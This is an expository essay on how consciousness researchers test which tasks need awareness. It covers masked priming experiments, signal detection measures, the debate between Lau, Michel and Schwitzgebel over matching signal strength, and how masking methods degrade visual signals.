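# Testing what consciousness is needed for with strong unconscious signals

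## Conscious and unconscious perception and how they are measured

Unconscious perception is the brain's processing of a stimulus that the person does not experience. Psychologists have studied it since the 1880s, mostly by presenting words, digits or pictures that people cannot see and testing whether they affect what people do next. If an unseen stimulus affects behaviour, the brain has evidently processed it unconsciously. If people can do a task only when they see the stimulus, researchers often conclude that the task needs consciousness. That conclusion is contested, because hiding a stimulus may also weaken the signal it leaves in the brain.

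*Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention* (Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene, 2002) reports three experiments in which 36 people judged whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than 5, pressing a right-hand button for larger and a left-hand button for smaller. Just before each target number, another digit, the prime, appeared for 29 milliseconds, masked by geometric patterns immediately before and after it. The researchers did not tell participants about the prime. When participants could anticipate when the target would appear, they answered 13.5 to 19 milliseconds faster if the prime and target were on the same side of 5 (a 1 before a 4, for example) than if they were on opposite sides. None of the 36 reported seeing a prime. When the researchers replayed the same displays and asked participants to compare the prime itself with 5, the participants did no better than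 guessing.

This is a knock-out design, an experiment that removes awareness of a stimulus and tests whether people can still do the task. Here they could still do part of it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (1998), in *Imaging unconscious semantic priming*, had already run a version of the number task while recording brain activity. They took signs of covert motor activity to mean that people were unconsciously applying the instructions to a digit they never saw. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes the speed-up as very robust, with many kinds of stimulus and in many laboratories.

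### Influence, full capacity and requirement

The number experiment supports the modest claim that an unconscious stimulus can influence how someone does a task. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that an unconscious stimulus can support the task at full capacity, meaning as well as a conscious signal of the same strength would. Sceptics about the unconscious tend to make a third claim, that the task requires consciousness. Each claim needs separate evidence, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from treating evidence for one as if it settled another.

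An unconscious stimulus can influence people without having all the effects of a conscious one. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, found that masked words affected how people judged the meaning of the next word, but only if that word followed within about 100 milliseconds. Visible pairs of words also left a memory trace that affected the response to the next pair, but masked pairs did not.

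Van den Bussche, Vermeiren and colleagues (2013), in *Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing*, measured how much weaker a word's effect is when people report not seeing it. They showed students the Dutch word for "red" or "blue" in black letters for 40 milliseconds, masked it, and then showed a row of symbols printed in red or blue. The students pressed a key to name the colour of the symbols, then said whether they had seen the word. A mismatch between word and colour slowed them by 140 milliseconds when they had identified the word with certainty, and by 33 milliseconds when they said they had not seen it.

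The display was identical on both kinds of trial, but that does not guarantee equal signal strength, so Van den Bussche and colleagues go too far in concluding that awareness made the difference with signal strength held constant. Signal strength here means how well a person's perceptual system can tell a feature apart from its alternatives, and the same 40-millisecond word can produce a stronger response in the brain on one trial than on the next. Their own data suggest this happened, since students were right 88% of the time when they felt certain of the word and 73% of the time when they were unsure. The experiment therefore shows influence without awareness, but leaves open how much of the missing 107 milliseconds is due to the lack of awareness.

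Lau (2009) explains in *Volition and the Function of Consciousness* that if a function requires consciousness, nobody could ever perform it unconsciously. In principle, a single experiment can therefore refute the claim that consciousness is required. In one study Lau reviews, people squeezed a device to win money, and a picture of a coin before each squeeze showed the stake. They squeezed harder for a pound than for a penny, even when a mask kept them from seeing which coin it was. Anyone who thinks that matching effort to a reward requires awareness of the reward must either give up that claim or find fault with the experiment.

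People often find fault with counterexamples to the claim that a function needs consciousness. A convincing counterexample must show that the participants were really unaware, that the effect is real, and that the unconscious process is the whole function in dispute. A 15-millisecond speed-up refutes the claim that number comparison cannot happen at all without consciousness, but not the claim that people need consciousness to compare numbers at full capacity. The second claim is more interesting and much harder to test.

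If people can do a task when a stimulus is visible but not when it is hidden, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the task requires consciousness. Lau worries that the method used to remove awareness may have disrupted too much of the unconscious processing as well, so a later study with a gentler method could find that people can do the task unconsciously.

One of the number experiments shows how a failure to find an unconscious effect can mislead. Naccache and colleagues showed a green square as a warning signal before a third of the targets. Primes that participants could not see sped up responses by 13.5 milliseconds on the warned trials and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 milliseconds on the rest. A laboratory that had run only the unwarned trials could have concluded that comparing numbers requires consciousness, when the primes had no measurable effect because participants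 were not attending at the right moment.

Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a commentary on a paper titled *Definitely maybe*, argue that even if a function never occurs without awareness, it may depend on something that usually accompanies awareness. Their example is duration. For years experimenters could hide a stimulus only by showing it very briefly, so when they compared seen with unseen stimuli, they were also comparing long with short ones. Continuous flash suppression, which hides an image shown to one eye by flashing changing high-contrast patterns to the other, can keep a stimulus out of awareness for seconds. With this method, unseen stimuli shown for longer seemed to have more effects, and Goldstein and Hassin infer that some functions credited to consciousness actually depended on how long the stimulus was shown.

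### What "conscious" means

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as the redness of red or, in an example from *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), the sweetness of sugar. Access consciousness is the availability of information for guiding action and behaviour, including speech. The question of what consciousness is needed for concerns the phenomenal kind. If "conscious" just meant "available for use in tasks", asking whether tasks need consciousness would be nearly trivial. Lau makes a similar complaint in a comment on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), saying that the field set out to explain phenomenal consciousness but keeps returning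 to basic perceptual function. Experimenters can only study experience through what people say or do, and reporting an experience already requires access. In *Studying unconscious processing* (2025), Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers with quite different theories, settle for a working definition on which people perceive something consciously if they could report having perceived it when asked. Some theorists, including Block, think that people can experience more than they can access. If they are right, a person might briefly experience a digit but be unable to report it, and the perception would be wrongly classified as unconscious.

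### Measuring awareness

An experiment on unconscious perception usually needs two measurements. An indirect measure detects the hidden stimulus's effect on something else, such as how quickly participants respond to the visible number in the number task. For a direct measure, participants answer questions about the hidden stimulus itself. The standard argument infers unconscious perception when the indirect measure shows an effect but the direct measure shows no awareness.

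Direct measures can be objective or subjective. An objective measure scores right and wrong answers, usually in a forced choice where "don't know" is not an option. A subjective measure uses the person's own rating of visibility or confidence. A common one is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" to "clear".

The two kinds of measure have given conflicting results from the start. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves by applying a light pressure to a finger, followed by a slightly stronger or weaker one. They guessed which was more intense and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. As Jimenez and colleagues recount, their guesses were better than chance even when they rated their confidence 0. For the next seventy years psychologists took results like this as evidence of unconscious perception. Then in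 1956 Charles Eriksen objected that a denial of awareness might reflect only a person's criterion, the amount of internal evidence they need before giving a response such as "I saw it".

Signal detection theory gives a way of separating how much someone can tell from how willing they are to say so. Take a task in which a faint pattern tilts either left or right, and suppose the evidence reaching the observer on each trial is a single number. Left-tilted patterns produce numbers scattered around one average, and right-tilted patterns produce numbers scattered around a higher one. The sensitivity measure d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread, or standard deviation. In practice researchers compute it from the responses:

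d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of right-tilted patterns that the observer calls "right", F is the proportion of left-tilted patterns that the observer calls "right", and z turns a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the two distributions coincide and the observer is guessing. Lau points out that d′ is mathematically just a signal-to-noise ratio, which is why researchers use it to estimate signal strength.

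If d′ is 1, we can put the average evidence at −0.5 for left-tilted trials and +0.5 for right-tilted trials, with a standard deviation of 1. An unbiased observer answers "right" whenever the evidence is above 0. On a right-tilted trial, this answer is correct unless noise lowers the evidence by more than half a standard deviation. With normally distributed noise, the observer is therefore correct on about 69% of right-tilted trials and, by symmetry, the same share of left-tilted trials, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

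Suppose the experimenter also asks, on every trial, whether the observer saw the tilt. Two observers who both have a d′ of 1 can answer very differently. A cautious observer might say yes only when the evidence lies more than 2.5 units from the midpoint in either direction, which happens on about 2% of trials. On the other 98%, this observer says no but still picks the correct tilt about 69% of the time. A more relaxed observer who says yes beyond 0.5 units reports seeing the tilt on about 66% of trials.

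We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the cautious observer perceives the tilt unconsciously, because the two observers might have the same faint experiences and differ only in what they are willing to call seeing. Stockart and colleagues call this the criterion problem. If participants are cautious, subjective measures will make unconscious processing look more extensive than it is.

Objective measures avoid some of this, but they can hide unconscious perception, because above-chance answers may themselves come from unconscious processing. The best-known possible example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex discriminate stimuli they deny seeing. Requiring chance performance also encourages experimenters to suppress a stimulus so heavily that it can no longer affect anything. And if d′ for a feature is used to estimate its signal strength, a stimulus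 that passes the strictest objective test has no signal by that estimate. Anyone looking for a strong unconscious signal must therefore rely partly on subjective reports, and so face the criterion problem.

Most of the researchers in Stockart's group recommend collecting both measures. They also recommend that the objective question be about the feature that is supposed to produce the effect, as when Naccache and colleagues asked whether the prime was larger than 5. When someone denies seeing a stimulus but discriminates it above chance, the group thinks there is currently no definitive way to tell whether the person perceived it unconsciously or used a cautious criterion for reporting that they saw it.

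### How far unconscious processing reaches

With measures this open to dispute, researchers disagree widely about what people can do unconsciously. In 2013 the psychologist Ran Hassin proposed the "Yes It Can" principle, which holds that unconscious processes can carry out every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can. He argued that conscious processing has severe capacity limits and may have evolved late, and cited studies of cognitive control, goal pursuit and reasoning. Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, replied that Hassin had left out conflicting evidence, that social psychologists often assume unawareness without testing for it, and that continuous flash suppression cuts activity so early in the visual system that we should not expect much reading or arithmetic to survive it. Goldstein and Hassin accepted many of the criticisms of the review, listed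 newer positive findings, and argued that searching for a function that only consciousness can perform is the wrong approach. Much of the evidence on Hassin's side shows only that unconscious stimuli have an influence, which is not enough to support the principle if "carry out" means performing a function as well as conscious processes do. But if continuous flash suppression removes most of the signal, a failure under it is also poor evidence that the task requires consciousness. Eriksson, Fontan and Pedale (2020), in *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness*, trace part of the deadlock to the practical difficulty of keeping a stimulus out of consciousness while leaving the brain able to process it.

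## The signal-strength argument and the objection that it removes consciousness itself

Lau, a neuroscientist, worries that a method for removing awareness may disrupt too much unconscious processing as well. The full argument has five steps:

1. People can do the task when they consciously see the stimulus.
2. An experimenter stops them from seeing it, for example by masking it, showing it very briefly, distracting them, giving them a drug or disrupting the brain with magnetic pulses. They can no longer do the task.
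3. Each of these procedures may weaken the unconscious signal as well as remove the experience.
4. The weakened signal may be too feeble to drive the task, whether or not the person is conscious of it.
5. The failure therefore fits two hypotheses: that the task needs consciousness, and that it needs a stronger signal than the procedure left behind.

An experiment on distraction that Lau discusses shows how easy it is to confuse the two hypotheses. People did a task in the centre of a screen while trying to ignore irrelevant moving dots. They could ignore the dots when the motion was above the threshold for perceiving it, but motion below that threshold distracted them. Brain imaging suggested that strong motion activated the prefrontal cortex, which then suppressed the motion signal. This could mean that people must be conscious of a distraction to inhibit it. It could also mean that the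 prefrontal cortex just needs a strong enough input before it suppresses anything, since the experimenters had made the motion perceptible by making it stronger. Lau asks in passing whether these two explanations might be the same, and critics have since made that possibility the main objection to the argument.

### Two tasks that share a signal

A small model shows how a loss of signal can imitate a need for consciousness. Suppose two tasks depend on the same visual signal, and each asks for a choice between two equally likely answers. Task A is a simple judgement that uses the whole signal. Task B takes more processing and picks up noise along the way, so only a third of the original d′ is left by the time the person decides. An unbiased observer's accuracy is

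accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

where d′ is the sensitivity available to that task and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An experimenter first shows the stimulus clearly, at a d′ of 3, and then masks it until d′ falls to 0.6.

| Stimulus | d′ of the signal | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 3 | 93% | 69% |
| Masked | 0.6 | 62% | 54% |

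If the experimenter runs 100 trials of each task, guessing gives an average score of 50% with a standard error of 5 points. A score has to reach about 59% before the usual one-sided test rules out guessing. The expected score is above that threshold on task A (62%) and below it on task B (54%). Scores vary by luck, so task A would reach the threshold in about three out of four repetitions of the experiment, and task B in fewer than one in five.

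Most experimenters would then report that people can do task A unconsciously but that task B requires consciousness. Yet nothing in the model represents consciousness. Performance on both tasks fell for the same reason, and performance on B was closer to the floor from the start.

More data would fix only half of this mistake. With 1,000 trials, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the experiment would detect above-chance accuracy on task B about four times in five. That result would refute the claim that people cannot do B at all without consciousness. But accuracy on B would still be 54% with the masked stimulus and 69% with the visible one, and someone could attribute the 15-point difference to consciousness. To test this, the experimenter needs to measure accuracy on B with a visible stimulus as weak as the masked one.

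The same difficulty affects a recent proposal for mapping the limits of the unconscious. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (2026) acknowledges that many failures to find unconscious effects may come from overly strict suppression. It recommends presenting stimuli in one consistent way and varying only the complexity of the task, which would keep differences between suppression methods from confounding the comparison. But the two-task model already follows that advice, since A and B share a stimulus and a mask, and it still produces a spurious limit. The experiment would find how complex a task this particular signal can support, and a stronger unconscious signal might support a more complex one.

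### Lau's two remedies

Lau's first remedy is to look for an unexpected pattern, in which people who are unaware of a stimulus can still use it for a sophisticated function but fail at a simple one. A weak signal cannot easily explain this pattern, because a signal too weak for the simple function should also be too weak for the sophisticated one. The simple function would then seem to need consciousness. In the two-task model, B's share of the signal is always a third of A's, so no amount of masking can reduce A to chance while B stays above it. An experimenter who found that pattern could therefore reject the model.

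This inference only works if both tasks use the same signal. A mask might destroy a stimulus's fine detail but spare its rough shape. People could then still do a sophisticated task that needs only the rough shape while failing a simple task that needs the detail, for reasons that again have nothing to do with consciousness. The experimenter also needs an independent reason to think that one task requires more signal than the other. "Simple" and "sophisticated" describe how a task looks to a psychologist, and a task that looks sophisticated may be easy for the visual system.

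Lau gives no example of the reversed pattern, but there is evidence for the first half of it. In 2007, Lau and Richard Passingham found that masked shapes could partly activate the wrong one of two word tasks, which suggests that an unseen stimulus can reach the processes that set up a task. However, the shapes influenced a process that a visible instruction was driving, and the reversed pattern also requires a simple function that fails with the same display.

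The second remedy is to match signal strength. The experimenter finds two conditions in which people are equally good at a forced choice about the stimulus but differ in how often they are aware of it, and then compares their performance on the task of interest. Lau suggests doing this with the blindsight patient GY, who is blind in only half of the visual field. An experimenter could show fainter stimuli on the sighted side until GY performed equally well on both sides. Lau also points to masked displays that produce equal accuracy but unequal awareness in people without brain damage.

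In the two-task model, matching gives the right answer. If the experimenter weakens a visible stimulus until its d′ is also 0.6, people score 54% on task B in both conditions, so awareness was clearly contributing nothing. If they instead scored 60% on B with the visible stimulus, something other than the measured signal strength would be helping them.

Samaha (2015), in *How best to study the function of consciousness?*, gives two further reasons to prefer this approach. First, a difference in awareness is enough, so the experimenter does not have to prove that anybody was completely unaware. Second, because people can still discriminate the stimulus in both conditions, a failure on the further task is less likely to mean that the stimulus was too weak. Samaha is interested in working memory, the short-term holding of information. If awareness helps people hold on to a stimulus, their memory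 should be better in the condition where they more often report seeing it, even though they discriminated it equally well in both.

Matching has its own weaknesses. Two displays that produce equal performance but different awareness must differ physically, and that difference could explain any effect on the task. Samaha suggests checking whether results on the task also vary with awareness across trials that use a single display. This removes the physical difference, but the signal may be stronger on the trials that people report seeing, as it probably was in the colour-word experiment. The match also depends on the question used to establish it. People might be equally good in both conditions at saying whether a pattern tilts left or right, but have a more precise idea of its angle in one. In that case, the experimenter has not equated signal strength.

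If performance still differed between the conscious and unconscious conditions after signal strength was matched, that would be evidence that an unconscious signal cannot support the task at full capacity, but it would not show that the task requires consciousness.

### Michel's version of the argument

Lau argued in 2009 that suppression might remove too much. Matthias Michel, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that it usually does. According to a machine-written summary that Michel approved, *Consciousness doesn't do that* (Michel, 2026) describes nearly all techniques for suppressing consciousness as techniques for suppressing signals. If so, it is unsurprising that unconscious states are useless in these experiments, because the degradation that made them unconscious also made them useless. In the abstract of a talk at Rutgers University, Michel (2025)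 concludes that most of the research only shows that the functions in question "falter when based on degraded sensory signals".

Michel compares a difference in signal strength to the difference between seeing with and without one's glasses. The comparison helps distinguish the signal from the stimulus, because taking off one's glasses makes the letters on a page harder to tell apart without changing the page. Attention and masking can have a similar effect.

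Michel adds a rule of thumb that harder tasks require stronger signals. *Consciousness doesn't do that* illustrates this with a lifting contest between Michel and an Olympic weightlifter. They would do equally well with a 20-gram weight, and the difference in strength would show only with heavy weights. Similarly, a weakened signal may be enough for an easy task but not for a hard one. Researchers who compare conscious with unconscious stimuli should then find a difference on hard tasks and little or none on easy ones. Many of them have taken this pattern as a sign that hard tasks need consciousness. Michel applies the argument to conditioning experiments, where people seem to learn an easy association without awareness but not a harder one.

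In the two-task model, the easy task loses more accuracy than the hard one (31 points against 15), but the hard task is the first to drop to a level that an experimenter cannot tell from guessing. The weightlifting example works differently, because the easy task is so easy that both contestants hit a ceiling. So whether weakening a signal produces a bigger difference on the harder task depends on where scores on the two tasks fall between chance and perfection, and an experimenter has to check those scores before assuming that it does. It would also be circular to call a task hard just because people fail it under masking. Slower responses or more errors with clearly visible stimuli would be better evidence of difficulty.

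Even when used carefully, the rule does not refute the idea that hard tasks need consciousness. That idea and the signal-strength hypothesis both predict that people will fail hard tasks first when a stimulus is suppressed, so the failures are not evidence for one over the other. Michel also appeals to simplicity, arguing that a strong signal obviously lets a system do more than a weak one and that consciousness isn't needed to explain the difference. That seems a good reason not to infer a role for consciousness from these experiments, but it is a much weaker reason to infer that consciousness has no role.

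Michel's title suggests the stronger conclusion, that consciousness doesn't do various things attributed to it. A commenter on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, which discusses the paper, called the title the paper's biggest problem because the argument only challenges the evidence that consciousness does these things. Michel agreed, remarked that a more accurate title would not sell as well, and added that in some cases there is positive evidence that people or animals manage without consciousness once the unconscious signal is stronger.

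### Why the need for consciousness seems obvious

Many people would believe, without looking at any experiments, that planning or self-control needs consciousness. Michel attributes this to two mistakes. The first, the consciousness-only fallacy, is to infer that a function requires consciousness because conscious states accompany it. In a contribution to Birch, Broom and colleagues (2022), *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?*, Michel gives the example of reaching for a cup of coffee. Research on the visual system suggests that a separate, unconscious visual state guides the hand, even though it feels as if the conscious sight of the cup does. Similarly, on one model of fear, an unconscious defensive circuit produces freezing by itself, though someone who feels afraid and freezes will naturally think the feeling caused it.

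The consciousness-first fallacy is to infer that a conscious state causes some behaviour because it is conscious, merely from the fact that it causes the behaviour. A conscious perception of a red light carries the information that the light is red, and an unconscious perception with the same information might make a driver brake just as well. Michel's example in the 2026 paper is holding the orientation of a pattern in mind. People who report having no visual imagery do this task as well as others, even though it feels as if the task depends on conscious imagery.

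Introspection is a poor guide here because people notice the functions they perform consciously but cannot notice the ones they perform unconsciously. *Consciousness doesn't do that* illustrates this with someone choosing a meal in a restaurant. If the person thinks of ordering a hamburger and consciously decides against it, they notice their self-control. If an unconscious process stops the thought of a hamburger from ever arising, they have exercised just as much control but have no memory of doing so. A lifetime of such experiences would convince almost anyone that self-control is conscious, however often it happened unconsciously.

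Michel claims that these intuitions give no good reason to believe that a function requires consciousness, so the evidence has to come from experiments. This does not show that the intuitions are wrong in any given case, and Michel does not say that it does. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied these intuitions systematically, and that much of the argument against them relies on striking cases, especially blindsight. Anyone who doubts that blindsight is unconscious will also have reason to doubt a large part of the case against intuition.

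### Is signal strength part of consciousness?

Matching conditions for signal strength only makes sense if signal strength is separate from consciousness. In the usual analogy, a researcher who wants to know whether tall people are better at basketball might reasonably compare people with the same training, but not people with the same bone length, because long bones are most of what makes a person tall. If being conscious of a stimulus consists partly in being able to discriminate it, then matching for discriminability is the same mistake, which statisticians call over-control.

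Lau and Michel both answer this objection by saying that consciousness and signal strength can vary separately. A person with blindsight has a strong signal and, on the usual interpretation, no experience. Schwitzgebel replies that this answer is not enough, because height and bone length can also vary separately. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night, since the tissue between the bones compresses during the day. A researcher could therefore hold bone length fixed by testing whether the same people play better basketball in the morning, when they are slightly taller. The study would miss nearly all of the effect of height, and it would confound height with the time of day.

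Schwitzgebel also gives a psychological example of two things that can occur separately even though one is part of the other. Extraversion includes sociability, assertiveness and energy. Some people are energetic without being sociable, so energy can occur without extraversion. But a study of whether extraverts are more likeable should not compare only people with equal energy, because that would remove part of the trait being studied.

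Signal strength can be part of consciousness only if some account of consciousness includes discriminating things. Schwitzgebel points to global workspace theory, a leading theory in the field. As Phillips and Brown summarise it in their review of Lau's 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, a representation is conscious just when it becomes available to a wide range of the brain's specialised systems, including attention, memory, planning and report. Supporters of the theory usually think that long-range neurons, mostly in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, broadcast the information to these systems. If discriminating a stimulus is one of the things that broadcasting allows, then discriminability looks like one aspect of being conscious.

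Another small model shows how matching discrimination could go wrong. Suppose a stimulus produces an early signal with a d′ of 1, and broadcasting the signal raises its d′ to 3. Task B again uses a third of whatever signal is available. People get it right 69% of the time when the stimulus is conscious and 57% of the time when it is not, and consciousness is responsible for the whole difference. To match discrimination, an experimenter weakens the conscious stimulus until its d′ is only 1 after broadcasting. Accuracy on task B is then 57% in both conditions, and the experimenter concludes that consciousness does nothing for the task.

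Matching produces equal discrimination and equal performance on task B in both models. These results lead to the right conclusion in the earlier model but a misleading one here, and the experimenter cannot tell from them alone which model is true. Schwitzgebel therefore calls it circular to use matched experiments as an argument against global workspace theory, since the method avoids over-control only if the theory is false.

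Phillips and Brown report that Lau acknowledges how controversial the assumption is. In the book, Lau treats "task-performance capacity" as the most serious confound in consciousness research and the one researchers have done least about. The term covers differences in the signal available to higher-level brain areas and the differences in potential performance that come with them. Phillips and Brown compare controlling for it to studying fame while controlling for how often people are recognised in public. Some theorists will think the capacity to perform tasks is as central to being conscious as being recognised is to being famous.

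Lau's own theory supports matching signal strength. According to the same review, Lau thinks that a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex determines whether activity in the sensory areas reflects the world or is only noise, and tags it accordingly. People consciously experience what the mechanism has tagged as real. A strong sensory signal could lack this tag and still be useful for many tasks, so on this theory experimenters should hold signal strength constant. Some versions of global workspace theory support not matching, so neither side can treat its preferred method as a neutral test.

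### The replies

Michel first responded, in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, by falling back on a weaker claim. If a researcher studied unconscious vision by asking people to close their eyes, or by giving them glasses that blur everything to the point of legal blindness, they would fail at every visual task. Nobody would conclude that all of these tasks require consciousness, because the researcher would have compared conscious vision with no vision. Michel thinks that heavy masking often amounts to the same thing, and claims to be able to design an experiment that would wrongly "show" that even simple conditioning requires consciousness, just by using a very faint stimulus followed by a high-contrast mask.

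Schwitzgebel agreed with almost all of this. A supporter of global workspace theory can accept the weaker claim that the unconscious condition must contain enough signal to give unconscious processing a chance to succeed. Michel needs only this claim to reject much of the existing evidence. The disagreement is about whether discrimination must also be equal in the two conditions.

Michel replied that supporters of global workspace theory cannot hold that discrimination is possible only after a signal enters the workspace, because that would rule out unconscious discrimination. It would be better for them to say that entering the workspace boosts discriminability. An experimenter should then still remove differences that arise before the workspace, but leave the boost alone. In the second model above, this would mean giving both conditions an early d′ of 1 and counting the rise to 3 as an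 effect of consciousness.

Schwitzgebel worried that even this might over-control, if the early signal is one of the causes of consciousness. That worry seems overstated, because over-control happens when researchers hold constant a part or an effect of the thing they are studying. Holding a cause of consciousness constant leaves less variation in consciousness to study, but does not hide its effect on performance. Suppose early signal strength helps with a task only because it makes people conscious of the stimulus. Then among stimuli with equally strong early signals, people should still do better with the ones they happen to be conscious of, and a matched experiment would detect this difference.

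The practical difficulty with Michel's compromise is more serious. A forced choice measures what a person can discriminate by the end of the process, so it includes any boost from the workspace. To match only the early signal, an experimenter needs another way to measure it, perhaps from activity in the visual cortex soon after the stimulus appears. The experimenter also needs a reason to think that this activity comes before consciousness, and supporters of rival theories disagree about when and where consciousness arises.

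Michel also put pressure on the idea that consciousness produces its effects by way of signal strength. Schwitzgebel had compared this to education, which raises people's income partly by getting them into better-paid occupations. A study that compared only people in the same occupation would underestimate what education does for income. Michel answered that if consciousness raises signal strength and signal strength then supports a task, four things should follow, and that there is evidence against each of them:

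- Signals should not be strong when consciousness is absent, but in blindsight they can be.
- More consciousness should bring a stronger signal, and in some cases it does not.
- A stronger signal should never make people worse at the task, but on one task GY did worse as the unseen stimulus got stronger.
- Nobody should manage the task without consciousness, but some learning seems to happen without it.

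These points count against a model in which consciousness is the only source of a strong signal, but less against one in which it is one of several sources. Some people get into well-paid occupations without much education, yet education still raises other people's incomes by way of their occupations. Michel replies that once signal strength can vary independently of consciousness, researchers are back to treating it as a possible confound. But a variable can be a confound and also carry part of the effect being studied. Occupation differs between people for reasons unrelated to education, which makes it worth controlling for, but it also carries part of education's effect, which makes controlling for it misleading. Whether researchers should match signal strength therefore depends on their question. Matching can show whether consciousness helps with a task beyond anything it does for discrimination,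 but not whether it helps at all.

Michel and Lau both object that blindsight is a much larger dissociation than the extra centimetre of height people have in the morning. Lau notes that patients can be right 80 or 90% of the time about things they deny seeing, and Michel points out that the cases range from very weak performance with consciousness to very good performance without it. Schwitzgebel replied by imagining a few people with hardly any bones, held up by plastic frames. They would be tall without long bones, but everyone else's height would still depend on bone length. Similarly, people with blindsight may discriminate stimuli by an unusual route, and it may still be a mistake to control for discriminability in ordinary people. Schwitzgebel presents this only as a possibility, and it would be much less appealing if experiments found large dissociations in healthy people using their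 ordinary visual systems.

Lau thinks that examples about what is usually the case miss the point of the science, because researchers want to know what constitutes consciousness in general, so that they can apply the answer to animals and machines. Bone length may be nearly the same thing as height in humans, but a general theory of height would have to cover jellyfish, which have no bones. Similarly, a few clear cases of strong signals without experience would be enough to show that signal strength is not the essential ingredient of consciousness. This is a good argument against equating the two, but signal strength may still play a part in how consciousness affects behaviour in a typical experiment on healthy students. Researchers need to know whether it does before deciding whether to match for it.

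Lau also complains that critics who build basic perceptual ability into phenomenal consciousness have changed the subject. Schwitzgebel offered a charitable reading on which phenomenal and access consciousness are different concepts but always occur together by natural law. Lau rejected it because cases in which the two seem to occur separately are part of what motivated the distinction. But it does not follow from the concepts alone that phenomenal consciousness and broadcasting are different things in the brain. A supporter of global workspace theory can agree about what needs explaining and still hold that broadcasting explains it.

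Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) argue that the word "consciousness" conflates two kinds of processing: the global broadcasting of selected information, and the brain's monitoring of its own processing, which gives a person a sense of being certain or mistaken. Matching for discrimination might remove part of the first kind without removing the second. Michel mentions that how well people bet on their own answers still differs between conditions after matching, as one would expect if the conditions differ in self-monitoring. So a task that shows no difference after matching could still depend on broadcasting. A difference that does appear is harder to dismiss, because over-control tends to hide effects of consciousness and does not ordinarily create them.

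Phillips and Brown raise a more basic challenge to the evidence Lau and Michel rely on. They doubt that blindsight is a clear case of unconscious perception, because patients might have weak experiences and be cautious about reporting them. They note that Lau accepts this kind of worry about many other studies of unconscious processing, and ask why it should not apply to GY. If this doubt is justified, the large dissociations shrink, which weakens the main reason for treating signal strength as separate from consciousness. Lau concedes in the comments that for anyone who equates consciousness with basic perceptual function, so-called unconscious perception either does not exist or is only weak and residual.

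With no agreement between the two sides, Lau and Michel appeal to the burden of proof. They argue that because a stronger signal lets almost any mechanical system do more, researchers should rule out signal strength before crediting consciousness with an effect. This is a reasonable demand on anyone who claims that a task requires consciousness, but it does not support the claim that the task can be done without consciousness, which needs a demonstration of somebody doing it unconsciously. The demand does not always require perfect matching. If a suppression method leaves people barely able to discriminate the stimulus, a failure under that method is poor evidence on either side's view, and researchers can measure how much ability each method leaves without first settling what consciousness is.

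## Masking, continuous flash suppression and how much signal they leave

Every method of hiding a stimulus interferes with it somewhere between the eye and whatever part of the brain produces experience. Early interference damages the image before most of the brain has received it, so unconscious processes lose as much of the signal as conscious ones. Later interference may leave more of the signal intact. How much we can learn about consciousness from a failed task therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter hid the stimulus.

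### Masking

In visual masking, the target appears briefly, and another pattern, the mask, appears just before it, just after it or both. *Unconscious neural processing differs with method used to render stimuli invisible* puts the upper limit on the target's duration at about 100 milliseconds.

*What's new in visual masking?* (Enns and Di Lollo, 2000) distinguishes two ways a mask can work. In integration masking, the visual system merges target and mask into a single pattern, as if one were printed on top of the other. This effect is strongest when the two appear at the same time and weakens about equally whether the mask comes earlier or later. It disappears once the stimulus-onset asynchrony (SOA), the time between the starts of the two stimuli, exceeds about 100 milliseconds.

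Enns and Di Lollo compare integration masking to adding noise to a signal, and noise lowers d′ by definition. Suppose two targets produce average responses 3 units apart, with a spread of 1, so d′ is 3. If the mask adds independent noise with a spread of 3, the total spread becomes √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, and d′ falls to 0.95. A person might well stop seeing the target at that point, but the mask would have caused this by destroying most of the signal.

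In interruption masking, the mask appears in the same place as the target before the brain has finished processing the target, and later stages of processing switch to the mask. The early response to the target can be quite strong, but it doesn't last. In metacontrast masking, the mask fits around the target's edges without overlapping it. This usually works best when the mask follows the target by some tens of milliseconds, so the target's first signals begin before the mask's. By changing the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the delay between the onsets of target and mask, experimenters can find metacontrast displays that produce equal accuracy but different awareness.

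Macknik and Livingstone recorded from the primary visual cortex of monkeys in 1998. A mask shown before the target mainly suppressed the burst of activity when the target appeared, while a mask shown after it mainly suppressed a second burst after the target had gone. Sandwich masking, which puts a mask before and after the target, interferes with both bursts. Harris and colleagues reported in 2011 that sandwich masking eliminated face-specific brain activity along with awareness of the faces.

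More sensitive methods can still find a trace of a masked image in brain activity. Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, showed 43 people faces and houses for 16.7 milliseconds between full-contrast masks, and asked them on every trial which had appeared. The average d′ was 0.02, which is almost pure guessing. The researchers then compared brain activity on these trials with activity produced by unmasked faces and houses in a separate scan. In the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, the pattern for a masked face was slightly more like the pattern for a visible face than like the pattern for a visible house. In regions further forward that specialise in faces and places, the evidence for such a difference was weak.

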